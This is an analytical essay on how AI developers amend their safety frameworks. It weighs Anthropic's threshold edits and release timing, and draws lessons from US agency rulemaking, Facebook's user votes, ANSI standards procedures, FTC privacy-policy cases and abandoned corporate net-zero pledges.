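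Declaring the threshold met is some evidence against the charge that Anthropic changes rules that get in its way, since the company could have reworded the threshold again or kept saying that it was close. But the declaration was less of a sacrifice than it looks, because Anthropic was about to sell shares and its lawyers had good reason to insist on disclosing such an important fact. Some investors may also have welcomed the news. In a statement reported by Techkoll, Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, alleged that Anthropic tells potential investors its competitive advantage is AI that can build itself.

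The July amendment is more awkward for Anthropic. On July 8, the company made the research threshold harder to meet for a lab whose progress would have slowed without AI. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, assessed the models as of July 15 and found less than the required doubling. According to Zinner, METR calculated that the figures in the report's private version implied a factor of 1.97.

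The answer might have been different under the old wording. Anthropic wrote in August that its AI models had been "a key factor" in sustaining its faster pace of progress, and the July edit affects labs in that position. Most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic lean towards thinking that the models hadn't crossed the threshold by July 15, but METR considers it plausible that they had.

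Outsiders can't settle this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the information could help other developers go faster, which is a real concern at this threshold.

Two facts count in Anthropic's favor. It disclosed the amendment near the front of the Risk Report, in a section on policy changes since the previous report that begins with this threshold. Crossing the threshold in July would also have had fairly mild consequences. The main one would have been an outside review, and METR did review the section on automated research.

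On November 30, 20 days after the determination, Anthropic announced several delays. Besides the pause before training its next model, it had stopped the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that the company had also limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its controls. Amodei presented these measures not as effects of the threshold but as voluntary first steps towards legislation he would like to see, "steps which we hope to formalize over time".

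### What timing can show about motive

Amending a policy shortly before a release is evidence of a bad motive only if that timing would be less likely without one. Short gaps between amendments and releases occur by chance more often than people tend to think. If a developer launches an important model every 60 days and amends its policy on dates unrelated to launches, any one amendment has about a 13% chance of falling in the eight days before a launch. Over eight amendments, the number Anthropic has made, the chance that at least one falls in that window is about 68%.

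Google published version 2.0 of its framework on February 4, 2025, and released an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Pro the next day, a gap as short as OpenAI's. But Google more likely chose the date because of the AI summit in Paris the following week, by which companies had promised to publish their frameworks.

Chance is a much weaker explanation for OpenAI's timing. The company had revised its framework only once, and on the same assumptions, the probability that the revision would come the day before a launch is one in 60. OpenAI also used the new text to assess o3, so the revision and the launch were clearly connected. That doesn't show why OpenAI made the changes, however. Companies prepare their safety assessments just before launches, so that is when staff discover problems with the rules, and honest corrections will cluster then along with self-serving ones.

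It helps more to ask whether the old rule would have changed the outcome, and whether the company could have given the same reasons months earlier. OpenAI's revision has the most suspicious date, but o3 would probably have passed under the old text. RSP 2.2 looks worse, because it relaxed the standard Anthropic was about to apply, for reasons the company could have given in March. The July edit falls between these two. It came shortly before the release and may have changed the outcome, but Anthropic had been discussing the wording publicly since April and avoided little by changing it.

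Looking only at the weeks before a release also misses changes that loosen a policy well in advance. Anthropic met its research threshold 259 days after version 3.0 had removed the implied promise to pause if safeguards weren't ready. That rewrite did more to reduce the consequences of crossing a threshold than any last-minute edit.

Most of the dates that would best indicate motive are private, and the change log gives only the date the new version took effect. Publication is the last step in amending the RSP, so work on version 2.2 must have begun before May 14, 2025. The charge against Anthropic's executives is mostly wrong if they proposed the new footnote before anyone knew that Claude Opus 4 might need ASL-3, and largely right if they proposed it after a security team reported that the company couldn't meet the old one.

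## Advance notice, public comment and stated reasons

A bus company that plans to cut a route could announce the change a month ahead, ask passengers what they think, and answer their objections when it explains its decision. It can fulfill any one of these duties without the others. An announcement gives passengers time to make other plans but no say in the decision. A survey lets them give their views, but the company can ignore them. If the company gives its reasons only after the route has closed, passengers can dispute them but probably won't get the route restored.

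AI developers usually give reasons for changing their safety policies, but they give them late. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google don't have to publish an amendment before it takes effect, and none of them promises to show outsiders a draft. Outsiders can therefore rarely influence an amendment before it applies. Their criticism may improve the next version, but any model released in the meantime is released under the text they objected to.

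Anthropic sometimes gives quite good reasons for its changes. In the July 2026 change log, it presented its edit to the research threshold as the answer to a question that had "come up in discussion". This is close to answering a public comment, but readers saw the answer together with the finished text and didn't learn what the other side had argued.

Anthropic is working to have outside reviewers finish assessing a Risk Report before the board and the trustees consider it. It has not announced a similar plan for amendments to its safety policy.

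### How US agencies change a rule

US administrative law has the most developed version of these duties. Under section 553 of the Administrative Procedure Act (APA) of 1946, a federal agency that wants to issue a binding rule generally has to

1. publish the proposal in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, with its legal authority for the rule,
2. let anyone interested submit written data, views or arguments,
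3. consider what they send,
4. publish the final rule with a short statement of its basis and purpose, and
5. wait at least 30 days before the rule takes effect.

An agency must follow the same steps to amend or repeal a rule as to issue one (Congressional Research Service, 2016). It must also respond to significant comments (Hart-Curran and Kranz, *Evading Notice and Comment in the Second Trump Administration*, 2026).

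The *Administrative Procedure Act*, as published by the National Archives, exempts a rule that "relieves a restriction" from the 30-day wait. This makes sense if the wait is mainly meant to give businesses time to comply, since they don't need time to prepare for fewer rules. But a developer that copied the law word for word would have to wait before tightening its safety framework and not before loosening it, which is the reverse of what it should do.

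Agencies can also skip notice and comment for

- interpretive rules, which explain how the agency reads an existing rule,
- general statements of policy, which explain how it plans to use its discretion,
- rules about its own organization and procedure, and
- any rule for which it has "good cause", because taking comments would be impracticable, unnecessary or contrary to the public interest.

Courts treat good cause as mainly for emergencies. A government manual from 1947 gives the example of an air accident investigation that shows a new safety rule is needed immediately. The exceptions for interpretive rules and policy statements would cover much more of what AI developers do. A ruling by Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer on what the RSP means resembles an interpretive rule. A whole safety framework looks a lot like a policy statement, because it explains how a company intends to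 act. So even if AI developers were federal agencies, they could argue that they didn't have to hold a comment period.

An agency can promise to take comments even when the APA doesn't require it. From 1971, the Department of Health and Human Services did this for rules about matters such as grants and benefits. It dropped the policy in March 2025, arguing that the extra procedure was costly and made it harder to adapt quickly. An AI developer could also drop a voluntary promise to take comments.

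### The reasons a court will accept

Agencies have to take their stated reasons seriously because a court can overturn a rule if the reasons for it are poor. Three Supreme Court cases set out most of what an agency must show when it changes its position.

*Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983) concerned regulators who had required new cars to have airbags or automatic seat belts and then dropped the requirement. They dropped it because they found that manufacturers would mostly install detachable belts, which might save few lives. The Supreme Court held that repealing a rule takes a reasoned explanation, just as adopting one does, and that the regulators hadn't explained why they didn't simply require airbags. An agency can also lose if its explanation contradicts the evidence or relies on factors Congress didn't intend it to consider.

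*FCC v. Fox* (2009) required less of agencies. The Federal Communications Commission had decided to treat isolated swear words on television as indecent, after years of allowing them. The Court held that an agency changing its policy must acknowledge the change and give good reasons for the new policy, but doesn't have to prove that it is better than the old one. The agency must give a more detailed explanation if the new policy contradicts its earlier factual findings, or if people have seriously relied on the old policy.

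In *DHS v. Regents* (2020), the Supreme Court reviewed the Department of Homeland Security's decision to end a program that protected from deportation about 700,000 people brought to the United States as children. The Court held that the department had failed to consider how much those people relied on the program, or whether to keep part of it. The Court also refused to consider fuller reasons that the department supplied nine months later. The department hadn't taken public comments before its decision, so the case shows that a duty to give reasons can work without a comment period.

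Agencies still lose in court over how they justify a change in policy. Law360's *DC Judge Undoes IRS Wind, Solar Tax Credit Limitations* reports that a federal judge canceled a tax notice because the government hadn't sufficiently explained the change or considered who had relied on the old position.

The requirement from *Fox* would be the easiest for AI developers to adopt, because it takes one sentence to write: "We are loosening this rule, and here is why." Under it, Anthropic would have had to specify which parts of its "mostly clarificatory" April 2026 update loosened the policy and which tightened it.

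### How agencies avoid taking comments first

Courts can review agencies' reasons, but agencies still look for ways to avoid the procedure. *Mississippi v. Department of Energy* (Oldham, 2026), a federal appeals court opinion, describes two. An interim final rule takes effect immediately, and the agency takes comments afterwards. A direct final rule takes effect later unless someone objects. Traditionally, if even one person objected, the agency withdrew the rule and started again with the ordinary procedure.

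The Energy Department had proposed efficiency standards for stoves through the ordinary process, and industry raised many objections. In 2024 it used a special statutory power to issue many of the same standards as a direct final rule, and it kept them in place although more than 20 states objected. In August 2026 the court ruled for the states that had sued.

The Environmental Protection Agency did better with an interim rule that delayed emissions deadlines for iron and steel plants, which it issued in July 2025 without taking comments first. Environmental groups sued, but the plants kept the benefit of the delay while the case was pending. During that time the agency took comments, and it issued a final rule in December. In July 2026 the court dismissed the challenge to the interim rule. According to Hart-Curran and Kranz, the judges reasoned that they could offer no meaningful relief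 even if the agency had lacked good cause, because it had since taken comments.

The largest current dispute is about repeal. Since February 2025, the White House has told agencies to repeal rules without comment if they consider them unlawful under recent Supreme Court decisions. One article in the Yale Journal on Regulation's *Notice & Comment* series suggests that this approach may succeed, and quotes the president's argument that enforcing an unlawful rule is contrary to the public interest. Another Yale Journal on Regulation article replies that comments are "unnecessary" only for routine changes of little consequence. Hart-Curran and Kranz report that few agencies have relied on the president's theory so far, but they cite a count in which about 31% of final rules between January 20 and July 31, 2025 skipped notice and comment for any reason. Law360's *Trump Admin Urges High Court To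 Curb APA Rule Vacatur* reports that the administration has asked the Supreme Court to decide whether judges may cancel a rule for everyone. If the Court decides they may not, a successful challenge to a repeal will have a narrower effect.

Taking comments after a rule is already in force has a mixed record. GAO, Congress's audit office, found in 2012 that agencies that had skipped comments before issuing a rule often asked for them afterwards and frequently changed the rule in response. But another count found that agencies never finalized about 60% of the interim rules they had issued since the early 1990s. An agency has little reason to hurry once its rule is in force, and the same is true of an AI developer whose new safety policy is already in effect.

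### A loosened threshold, with dates

Suppose a lab requires strong safeguards for any model that could give a novice "meaningful help" in making a biological weapon, and it wants to narrow that requirement to models that could guide a novice "through every step". If it followed the agencies' procedure in 2027, the timetable might look like this.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| January 11 | The lab publishes the old and new wording, its evidence, and a list of the models it expects the change to affect |
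| March 12 | The comment period closes after 60 days, a common length (the APA doesn't set one) |
| April 30 | The lab publishes the final text, its reasons and its answers to the main comments |
| May 30 | The new text takes effect |

A biosecurity researcher might write that a novice who gets nine steps out of ten from a model could find the tenth in a library. Under *State Farm*, the lab would have to explain why it didn't choose something in between, such as "most of the steps". Under *Fox*, it would have to admit that the change loosens the policy and explain what it had learned since deciding that meaningful help was dangerous enough. Under *Regents*, it would have to consider who had relied on the old wording, such as employees who joined because of it.

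The procedure would also make it harder to change a rule to suit a release. If the lab planned to release a model in March, it would have to follow the old wording or wait for the new wording to take effect.

The whole process takes 139 days. Anthropic amended the RSP four times in the 134 days after version 3.0, so using this process for every edit would have slowed it down a great deal. But not every edit would need the full process. Anthropic could fix typos and formatting through a direct final rule, posting the corrections and letting them take effect in two weeks unless someone objected. To tighten the policy urgently, it could claim good cause, apply the new text at once and take comments later.

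### What doesn't carry over to a company

An agency answers the biosecurity researcher carefully because a judge may read the answer. No court would review the lab's answer, so the lab could write "we considered this comment and disagree" and go ahead. The main penalty for a bad answer would be embarrassment, and only if someone well known noticed it.

A company can also choose its own aims, whereas Congress sets the purpose of an agency's rules. For example, the Energy Department must weigh seven factors listed in law before it sets an efficiency standard. If the lab said it had loosened the threshold to keep up with competitors, nobody could object that the law doesn't allow that reason. OpenAI is a partial exception because its directors may consider only the company's mission in safety and security decisions, though they can interpret that mission broadly.

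Comments on technical rules tend to come from organizations with money at stake, and for a safety framework the best-informed of these would be rival labs. They might support a looser threshold because it would make their own look less lax, or demand costly safeguards that they don't use themselves. The lab proposing the change could then cite the comments it liked as evidence of outside support. It could reduce this problem by publishing every comment with the writer's employer, but it couldn't make independent experts take the time to review the draft.

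Secrecy is the hardest problem for public comment. Courts generally expect an agency to disclose the data behind a rule so that people can challenge it. But the lab can't publish test results that show which steps of making a weapon its model gets right, so most outsiders would have to judge the new wording without the evidence for it. A few vetted reviewers could see the results in confidence, as they do with Anthropic's Risk Reports. Their comments would probably be better than those from an open invitation, but the lab would be choosing its own critics.

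### Facebook let its users vote

In February 2009 Facebook changed its terms of use, then withdrew the changes after an outcry and offered users a say in future ones. A proposal that attracted more than 7,000 comments would go to a user vote, which would bind Facebook if more than 30% of active users took part. Scientific American's *Will Facebook let members vote on proposed changes?* put that threshold at 52.5 million people. Facebook held three votes.

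| Vote | Votes cast | Votes needed to bind Facebook | What voters preferred | What Facebook did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2009 | Over 600,000 | About 60 million | The new text, by about 74% | Adopted the new text |
| June 2012 | 342,632 | About 270 million | The old text, by 87% | Adopted the new text |
| December 2012 | 668,872 | About 300 million | The old text, by 88% | Adopted the new text, which ended the votes |

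Turnout never got far above 0.3%, so every vote would have missed even a 1% threshold. Facebook talked about lowering the threshold after the first vote, according to ABC News' *Facebook To Adopt New Governing Documents*. It didn't, and because the threshold was a percentage of users, the number of votes required grew about fivefold as the site grew.

Facebook's last user vote was partly about whether to abolish voting. Elliot Schrage, the company's head of communications, set out the plan in *Proposed Updates to our Governing Documents* (2012). He argued that the rule triggering a vote after 7,000 comments rewarded the quantity of comments over their quality. He had a point. EPIC's *Facebook Users Force Vote on Privacy Changes* (2012) reports that one campaign group had generated 30,000 comments on the German version of a policy earlier that year. But users couldn't force a vote without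 that kind of campaign. When 589,141 people voted to keep the existing documents, Schrage replied in *Our Site Governance Vote* (2012) that the result was only advisory and that the new documents would take effect that day.

At Facebook, comments seem to have achieved more than votes, which never stopped the company from adopting what it had proposed. ITPro's *Facebook vote confirms new terms despite low turnout* quotes researchers who had called the 2009 vote "democracy theatre". Schrage wrote in *The Facebook Site Governance Vote* that the company had processed more than 150,000 comments since 2009 and made dozens of substantive changes in response. In December 2012, after comments and talks with regulators, Facebook clarified its proposals on sharing data with affiliated companies. This is Facebook's own account, but the comments did change some of the wording. After abolishing the votes,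 Facebook kept a seven-day comment period for significant changes.

### Standards bodies answer each objector

The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) accredits organizations that write voluntary standards for US industry. ANSI (2025) requires them to announce any plan to create, revise or withdraw a standard and to take public comments on the draft. They must send each objector a written answer with reasons and, if the objection remains unresolved, tell the objector how to appeal. If they then make a substantive change to the draft, they must invite comments on that too. To guard against capture, ANSI's usual criteria bar any single interest group, such as manufacturers, from holding more than a third of the seats on a body that votes on safety standards.

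Like Anthropic, ANSI calls its rulebook "a living document", but it invites comments on every proposed change to the procedures and reissues them each January. When one person commented on a sentence about appeals, ANSI declined to change it and explained that the text "does not require revision" because it expressed a generally understood idea.

Standards bodies have strong incentives to follow these rules. ANSI can refuse to approve a standard or withdraw a body's accreditation, and a standard is of little use if the companies it was written for ignore it. An AI developer needs no outside agreement to change its own framework, and ANSI's limits on who holds the seats would have little effect when one company holds them all. But a developer could easily adopt the practice of answering comments in writing, since a safety framework is unlikely to attract 30,000 of them.

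### Drafts from AI developers

No frontier AI developer appears to have published a draft amendment, invited comments and then published its answers. Some have done part of this. xAI published a draft framework in February 2025, which METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* links to, and released a final version that August. Outsiders therefore had about six months to object, though xAI had no duty to answer them.

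OpenAI labeled its first Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, a beta version, and the nonprofit SaferAI sent OpenAI written feedback. SaferAI praised the plan to run safety tests at every doubling of effective computing power, while Anthropic waited for a fourfold increase. It also suggested ways to make the framework more robust. OpenAI doesn't seem to have published a reply. Anthropic consulted more privately, and thanked METR (then called ARC Evals) for its help with the first Responsible Scaling Policy.

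The developers have had more influence over a government draft. Data Privacy + Security Insider describes a voluntary White House framework under which AI companies would submit their most advanced models to the government before release. The White House reportedly sent the draft to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which jointly sent back edits.

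## The FTC's cases on retroactive privacy-policy changes

Under US consumer law, the Federal Trade Commission holds that a company may not apply a materially weaker privacy policy to data it collected under an earlier one unless the people whose data it holds actively agree. The company may still set new rules for data it collects later. If the same reasoning covered safety frameworks, AI developers would have much less freedom to loosen them.

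The FTC relies on Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans deceptive and unfair business practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that affects their choices. It is unfair if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. Unfairness matters more for amendments, because a company can act unfairly even if it was sincere when it wrote its old policy.

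### Gateway Learning

Gateway Learning sold "Hooked on Phonics", products that teach children to read. It promised on its website not to sell, rent or lend customers' personal information without their explicit consent, and not to give anyone information about children under 13. In April 2003 it began renting out parents' names, addresses, phone numbers and purchase histories, along with their children's gender and age range.

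On June 20 Gateway posted a new policy that allowed it to share customers' contact details with "reputable companies". Until July 1 it continued to rent out data it had collected under the old policy, and it earned about $4,608 in all.

Gateway had told customers that its privacy policy might change, and had promised to announce any material change on its site or by email and let them opt out. The FTC charged in its complaint, *In the Matter of Gateway Learning Corp* (2004), that Gateway had broken its promises about sharing data and deceived customers by not announcing the change. It also charged that applying the new policy to data Gateway had already collected was unfair in itself. Howard Beales, the agency's head of consumer protection, said in the FTC's announcement, "You can change the rules but not after the game has been played." This was the agency's first case about a material change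 to a privacy policy.

Gateway settled without admitting to breaking the law. The FTC's order required it to give up the $4,608 and barred it from applying any future material change in its privacy policy to data it already held unless the customer opted in. This opt-in requirement went further than Gateway's promise, which had only let customers opt out. A clause reserving the right to change a policy therefore seems to give little protection to a company that weakens the rules for data it already has.

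### Facebook and 1Health

Facebook changed its privacy policy in November 2009, seven months after its first user vote. In December it made public some information that users had been able to hide, including their friend lists and profile pictures. According to the FTC's complaint, published in *Federal Trade Commission Decisions*, about 586,000 users had blocked their friends' apps from seeing any of their profile information, and Facebook overrode that choice for the information it had made public. The FTC argued that a friend list could reveal someone's political views or sexual orientation to an employer.

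Unlike Gateway, Facebook notified its users. It made each of them click through several pages, where it promised "more control" and offered to keep their "Old Settings". But it didn't adequately explain that some of the old settings would stop working. The FTC charged that this omission was deceptive and that applying the change to existing information without users' informed consent was unfair.

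The 2012 order required Facebook to get a user's express consent before sharing information more widely than the user's settings allowed. Facebook also had to explain the sharing somewhere other than in its privacy policy. The FTC reported that the commissioners approved the order by 3 votes to 1, with J. Thomas Rosch dissenting partly because Facebook had expressly denied liability.

The third case concerned 1Health, formerly called Vitagene, which sold genetic tests and had promised to share customers' health data only in limited circumstances, such as with a customer's doctor. In 2020 it rewrote its policy to allow sharing with companies such as supermarket chains and supplement makers. The FTC alleged that 1Health applied the new policy to existing customers without telling them or getting their consent. Under the settlement, which the FTC made final in September 2023, the company had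 to pay $75,000 and get express consent before sharing health data, whether customers had provided it before or after the change. The payment also settled claims of lax security and broken promises about deleting data.

These sums are small, but an order makes the next violation much more expensive. Each violation of 1Health's order could cost the company up to $50,120, and in 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion to settle charges that it had violated its 2012 order. But all three companies settled the original charges, so no court ruled on the FTC's reasoning in these cases.

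### What makes a change retroactive

A change to a privacy policy is retroactive if it applies to information the user has already handed over and can't take back. A parent who bought a reading kit from Gateway in May 2003 had already given the company her address and her child's age when the new policy appeared. She could stop buying from Gateway, but she couldn't retrieve details it had rented to a marketer. A parent who first visited the site in August could read the new policy and shop elsewhere.

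The FTC treats the same new wording as unfair to the first parent and acceptable for the second because only the second could reasonably have avoided the injury. The 1Health case is a clear example, since nobody can replace their DNA after a company shares it.

Most amendments to safety frameworks appear to change only the rules for a developer's future conduct. For example, a developer might lower a safeguard in July for models it will release from August onward. That change would be retroactive only if someone had given something up because of the old text and couldn't get it back.

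### The FTC's position since 2024

In February 2024 FTC staff warned AI companies against quietly changing their terms to train models on customers' data. They wrote that it may be unfair or deceptive for a company to loosen its data practices and tell customers only through "a surreptitious, retroactive amendment". They added that users attracted by privacy commitments may have no recourse if the company later withdraws those commitments, because switching services can be hard. Many people have a similar complaint about safety promises, but the warning covered only data.

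The agency kept the principle after its leadership changed in 2025. Ferguson, the new chairman, wrote in *In re 23andMe Holding Co., et al* (2025), a letter about the bankruptcy of another genetic testing company, that promises users had relied on when they provided their data "must be kept". He wanted any buyer of the company to accept the existing privacy policies, including when making later changes to them. In March 2026 the FTC acted against the dating app OkCupid for giving an outside company access to nearly three million users' photos. That case has little bearing on amendments because OkCupid had broken its policy rather than changed it.

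Other signs suggest that the agency wouldn't stretch the principle very far. Perkins Coie's *Privacy Law Recap 2025* reports that the agency's leaders have said they are moving away from novel uses of Section 5. Christopher Mufarrige, the agency's head of consumer protection, gave his own views in *Prepared Remarks for Venable Advertising Law Symposium* (2026). He argued that privacy is often a secondary feature of a product, so claims about it may be less likely to affect what people buy. If privacy is secondary to most buyers, they probably think even less about a developer's procedure for handling models that could help make weapons.

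The FTC can also read promises broadly. In a policy statement proposed in the summer of 2026, it suggested that AI companies may deceive consumers if they distort their systems' answers for undisclosed ideological reasons. That theory relies partly on implied claims about what the systems are good for. The claims in a safety framework are far more explicit, so the main obstacle to an FTC case over a framework may be the agency's priorities.

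### Would the same reasoning cover a safety framework?

The argument that a loosened safety framework is unlawful in the same way has four premises:

1. The developer made a public promise.
2. People relied on it.
3. The change was material.
4. They can't undo what they did in reliance on it.

Developers would dispute the first by pointing out that they call their frameworks living documents. Gateway's warning that its policy might change didn't protect it, but Gateway had also broken its promise to announce changes. Anthropic does announce its amendments, so it would be hard to show that an amendment deceived anyone. A better deception claim would be about the early Responsible Scaling Policy, which many readers took as a binding promise to pause. The FTC could ask whether reasonable customers shared that impression and whether it affected what they bought.

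An unfairness claim would depend more on the other premises, which hold to different degrees for different people.

| Person | Relied on the promise? | Was the change material to them? | Can they undo their reliance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | Sometimes, if safety affected the choice of product | Perhaps | Usually, by canceling |
| Employee who joined because of the policy | Yes | Yes | Only partly |
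| Investor | Perhaps | If it affects the value of the shares | Usually, by selling, though perhaps at a loss |
| Member of the public who never used the product | Rarely in a way a court would recognize | Yes for their safety, but not for any purchase | They handed nothing over, but they can't escape the risk |

Section 5 most obviously protects customers. A customer who pays by the month can easily avoid the injury by canceling. A hospital that signed a three-year contract and rebuilt its software around one model has a better argument, because switching would take time and money. But it would still have to show an injury, and its model may work exactly as before, while most of the extra danger falls on people outside the hospital.

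Employees have the strongest case that they relied on a developer's safety promise. An engineer might turn down a better-paid job because a developer promised to halt if its safeguards weren't ready, and the developer might drop that promise two years later. Resigning wouldn't give her those years back. Section 5 mainly protects consumers, but the FTC has also used it for workers. In February 2026 it announced a $100 million settlement with Walmart over claims that the company had misled delivery drivers about their earnings. Lost pay is much easier to value than a dropped safeguard, though. The engineer could instead sue for fraud, but she would generally have to prove that the developer didn't intend to keep the promise when it made it. She may also own shares that rose in value when the developer dropped the promise.

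An investor would normally turn to securities law, which requires a misleading statement and usually a loss. Anthropic told investors before its share sale that it may rewrite its policy, so they would struggle to argue that an amendment misled them. They also might not lose money, since a looser policy could let the company release products sooner and raise its share price. An investor would have the best chance of winning after an accident, if the company had claimed to follow safeguards it had already abandoned.

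### The people who never used the product

The law in these cases protects people in their dealings with a company. Members of the public who never used the product had no such dealings. They didn't buy anything because of the safety framework, and most have never heard of it. Private parties cannot sue under the FTC Act, so the most these people could do under it is ask the agency to act.

Non-users also have the most at stake. Even if a company had a billion users, about seven in eight people in the world would not be among them, so if its model helped someone start a pandemic, most of the victims would probably be non-users. Customers at least get a better or earlier product in exchange for the added risk and can leave if they dislike the terms, while non-users can't opt out.

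The public arguably relied on these promises in a different way, by not demanding laws. If legislators held back because developers had promised to restrain themselves, the public went without binding rules it could have had for years. That seems to me the most serious form of reliance here, but no court is likely to treat it as a consumer injury, and it would be very hard to prove what a legislature would otherwise have done.

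An unfairness claim is slightly more promising for non-users than a deception claim, because it doesn't require them to have relied on anything. They clearly can't avoid the injury, as the test requires. But the FTC would have to treat them as consumers and show that this amendment was likely to cause substantial harm. The developer could reply that a catastrophe remained very unlikely. The agency would also have to weigh the benefits of releasing the model. In December 2025 it set aside its order against Rytr, an AI writing service, partly because the original complaint hadn't accounted for the benefits of AI.

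### Complaints against OpenAI

Outsiders can prompt the FTC to act. The privacy group EPIC and several others filed a complaint nine days after Facebook began its December 2009 changes, according to EPIC's *FTC Facebook Settlement*. The final order came 31 months later, a period in which an AI developer could release several generations of models.

EPIC has since tried the same approach with an AI developer. In its 2024 complaint, *In re OpenAI*, it asked the FTC to investigate OpenAI for unfair and deceptive practices and to obtain an injunction. In part of the complaint, EPIC accuses OpenAI of giving other businesses the means to deceive people or treat them unfairly, through its programming interface and its store for customized chatbots. The FTC had made a similar accusation against Rytr, but later set that order aside, concluding that the theory, as the agency had pleaded it, had no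 legal basis. That part of EPIC's complaint therefore looks unlikely to succeed with the current commissioners.

States can enforce their own consumer protection laws without waiting for the FTC. On June 1, 2026, Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI and Sam Altman under the state's Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act. The Washington Examiner's *Florida attorney general sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over deceptive practices* (2026) describes it as the first suit by a state against the company and its CEO. The state alleges that they put profits ahead of users' safety and failed to build safeguards into ChatGPT. In its complaint, the Florida Attorney General says that Altman personally directed the product's "safety policies". The suit alleges harm to people in Florida from a product already in use. Consumer law covers that kind of harm much more easily than the risk to everyone else when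 a developer rewrites a threshold in its safety policy.

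## Abandoned net-zero pledges as a precedent

Thousands of companies have promised to cut their greenhouse gas emissions, many of them to "net zero", which means removing or offsetting whatever they still emit. They mostly make these pledges voluntarily and can revise them on their own, as AI developers can with their safety frameworks. But many climate targets have already expired, so researchers can count how many companies met them.

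### What happened to the targets for 2020

The best count comes from *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes* (Jiang, Kim and Lu, 2025). They followed 1,041 companies with emissions targets ending in 2020, using data from CDP, a nonprofit that surveys companies about their emissions every year. They kept only targets that ran for more than three years and covered at least 80% of a company's direct emissions or of the emissions from the energy it bought.

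| Outcome | Companies | Share | Issued a press release about the outcome | Had news coverage of the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Met the target | 633 | 60.8% | 12 | 48 |
| Missed it | 88 | 8.5% | 0 | 3 |
| Target disappeared | 320 | 30.7% | 0 | 0 |

Companies in the last group still answered CDP's survey but stopped reporting on their targets before meeting them. Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025) gives the example of Finnair. When 2020 arrived, the airline's financial statements didn't mention its target for that year. It had set two new targets, for 2025 and 2045.

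Some of these companies had replaced the old target with a more ambitious one, so a target's disappearance doesn't always mean the company missed it. But Jiang and colleagues used disclosed emissions to check the targets for total emissions, and found that 63% of those companies would have missed them. If that share held for all 320, about 28% of the sample missed their targets, over three times the reported figure. The pandemic isn't much of an explanation, since only 15% of the disappearances happened in 2020.

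Jiang and colleagues found that companies that missed their targets saw, on average, no significant change in share prices, the tone of media coverage, environmental ratings or the number of environmental proposals from shareholders. Announcing the targets years earlier had improved the companies' ratings and media coverage, but not their share prices. Companies that set targets later also tended to have worse environmental records, perhaps because they had noticed that no one checked whether targets were met.

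Only 26 of the 78 sustainability reports that the researchers found for companies with missed targets acknowledged the failure. The three companies whose failures reached the news, FedEx, Kraft Heinz and Gildan Activewear, had all admitted them. After the headlines about FedEx and Kraft Heinz, their shares did 4% to 6% worse than expected over about two weeks. Two cases prove little, but a company deciding whether to admit a failure might reasonably worry about a similar reaction from investors. Anthropic took a similar risk when it disclosed its four shortfalls in 2024.

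Targets disappeared more often in countries that required environmental disclosure. Jiang and colleagues suggest that companies under more pressure may find dropping a target less damaging than missing it, but they acknowledge that companies in other countries may have reported their successes less accurately. The first explanation would fit the worry that a strict rule against amending a safety framework leads developers to get around it in other ways.

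### Why AI promises are harder to count

A climate target has a number and a date, so anyone with a company's emissions data can check whether it cut emissions by 20% by 2020 as promised. The data are mostly the company's own, but the units stay the same. Anthropic's threshold for automated research has no date, has had three definitions in 2026, and depends on evidence that is largely confidential. If a developer never declares that a model has crossed a threshold, outsiders often can't tell whether the model fell short or the developer interpreted the threshold in its own favor. A researcher who tried to repeat the 2020 study for safety frameworks would therefore struggle to tell which commitments had been missed. The dated goals in Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap would be the easiest place to start.

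In other ways AI developers are easier to watch. There are about a dozen safety frameworks, not a thousand, and critics start comparing a new version with the old one within hours. That attention probably helps, since companies with more media coverage of their emissions were less likely to let a target disappear. A developer would find it hard to drop a famous promise unnoticed, but could more easily change a few words of a threshold without attracting much attention, as Anthropic did in July.

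A broken safety promise can also be harder to repair than a broken net-zero pledge. A company that misses its emissions target can repair some of the damage by making deeper cuts the following year, but a developer can't do much about a pandemic that its model has already helped someone to start.

### BP and Shell ask their shareholders

BP and Shell both retreated from climate plans that their shareholders had endorsed. BP's *2022 AGM poll results* (2022) show that 88.5% of votes cast in May 2022 favored its net-zero plan. The plan included cutting oil and gas production by 40% by 2030. Shell won almost 89% in a similar vote in 2021, which S&P Global (2022) describes as advisory.

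| Retreat | Did shareholders vote on it? | How they voted at the next annual meeting |
|---|---|---|
| BP, February 2023 | No | Over 90% to re-elect the chair |
| Shell, March 2024 | Yes, two months afterward | 78.2% for the weaker plan |
| BP, February 2025 | No | 75.7% to re-elect the chair |

BP first retreated nine months after the vote. It had promised to cut emissions by 35% to 40% by 2030 and now aimed for 20% to 30%. According to BBC News' *BP faces green protest over new climate goals*, five large pension funds learned of this from the media. They asked for a new vote, and BP refused because it didn't consider the change in strategy to be material. BP decided for itself whether its amendment was important, as OpenAI presumably does under its Frontier Governance Framework.

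Two years later, when BP was about to announce a "fundamental reset", 46 institutional investors wrote to its chair, Helge Lund, asking for another vote, according to Argus Media's *Investor group urges BP to allow new climate vote* (2025). BP went ahead with the reset without holding a vote. It dropped its limit on oil and gas production and reduced its low-carbon investment, but kept its ambition of reaching net zero by 2050. In a statement quoted in Morningstar's *BP to Slash Green Spending and Lift Oil and Gas Investment*, Lund said the board supported the reset.

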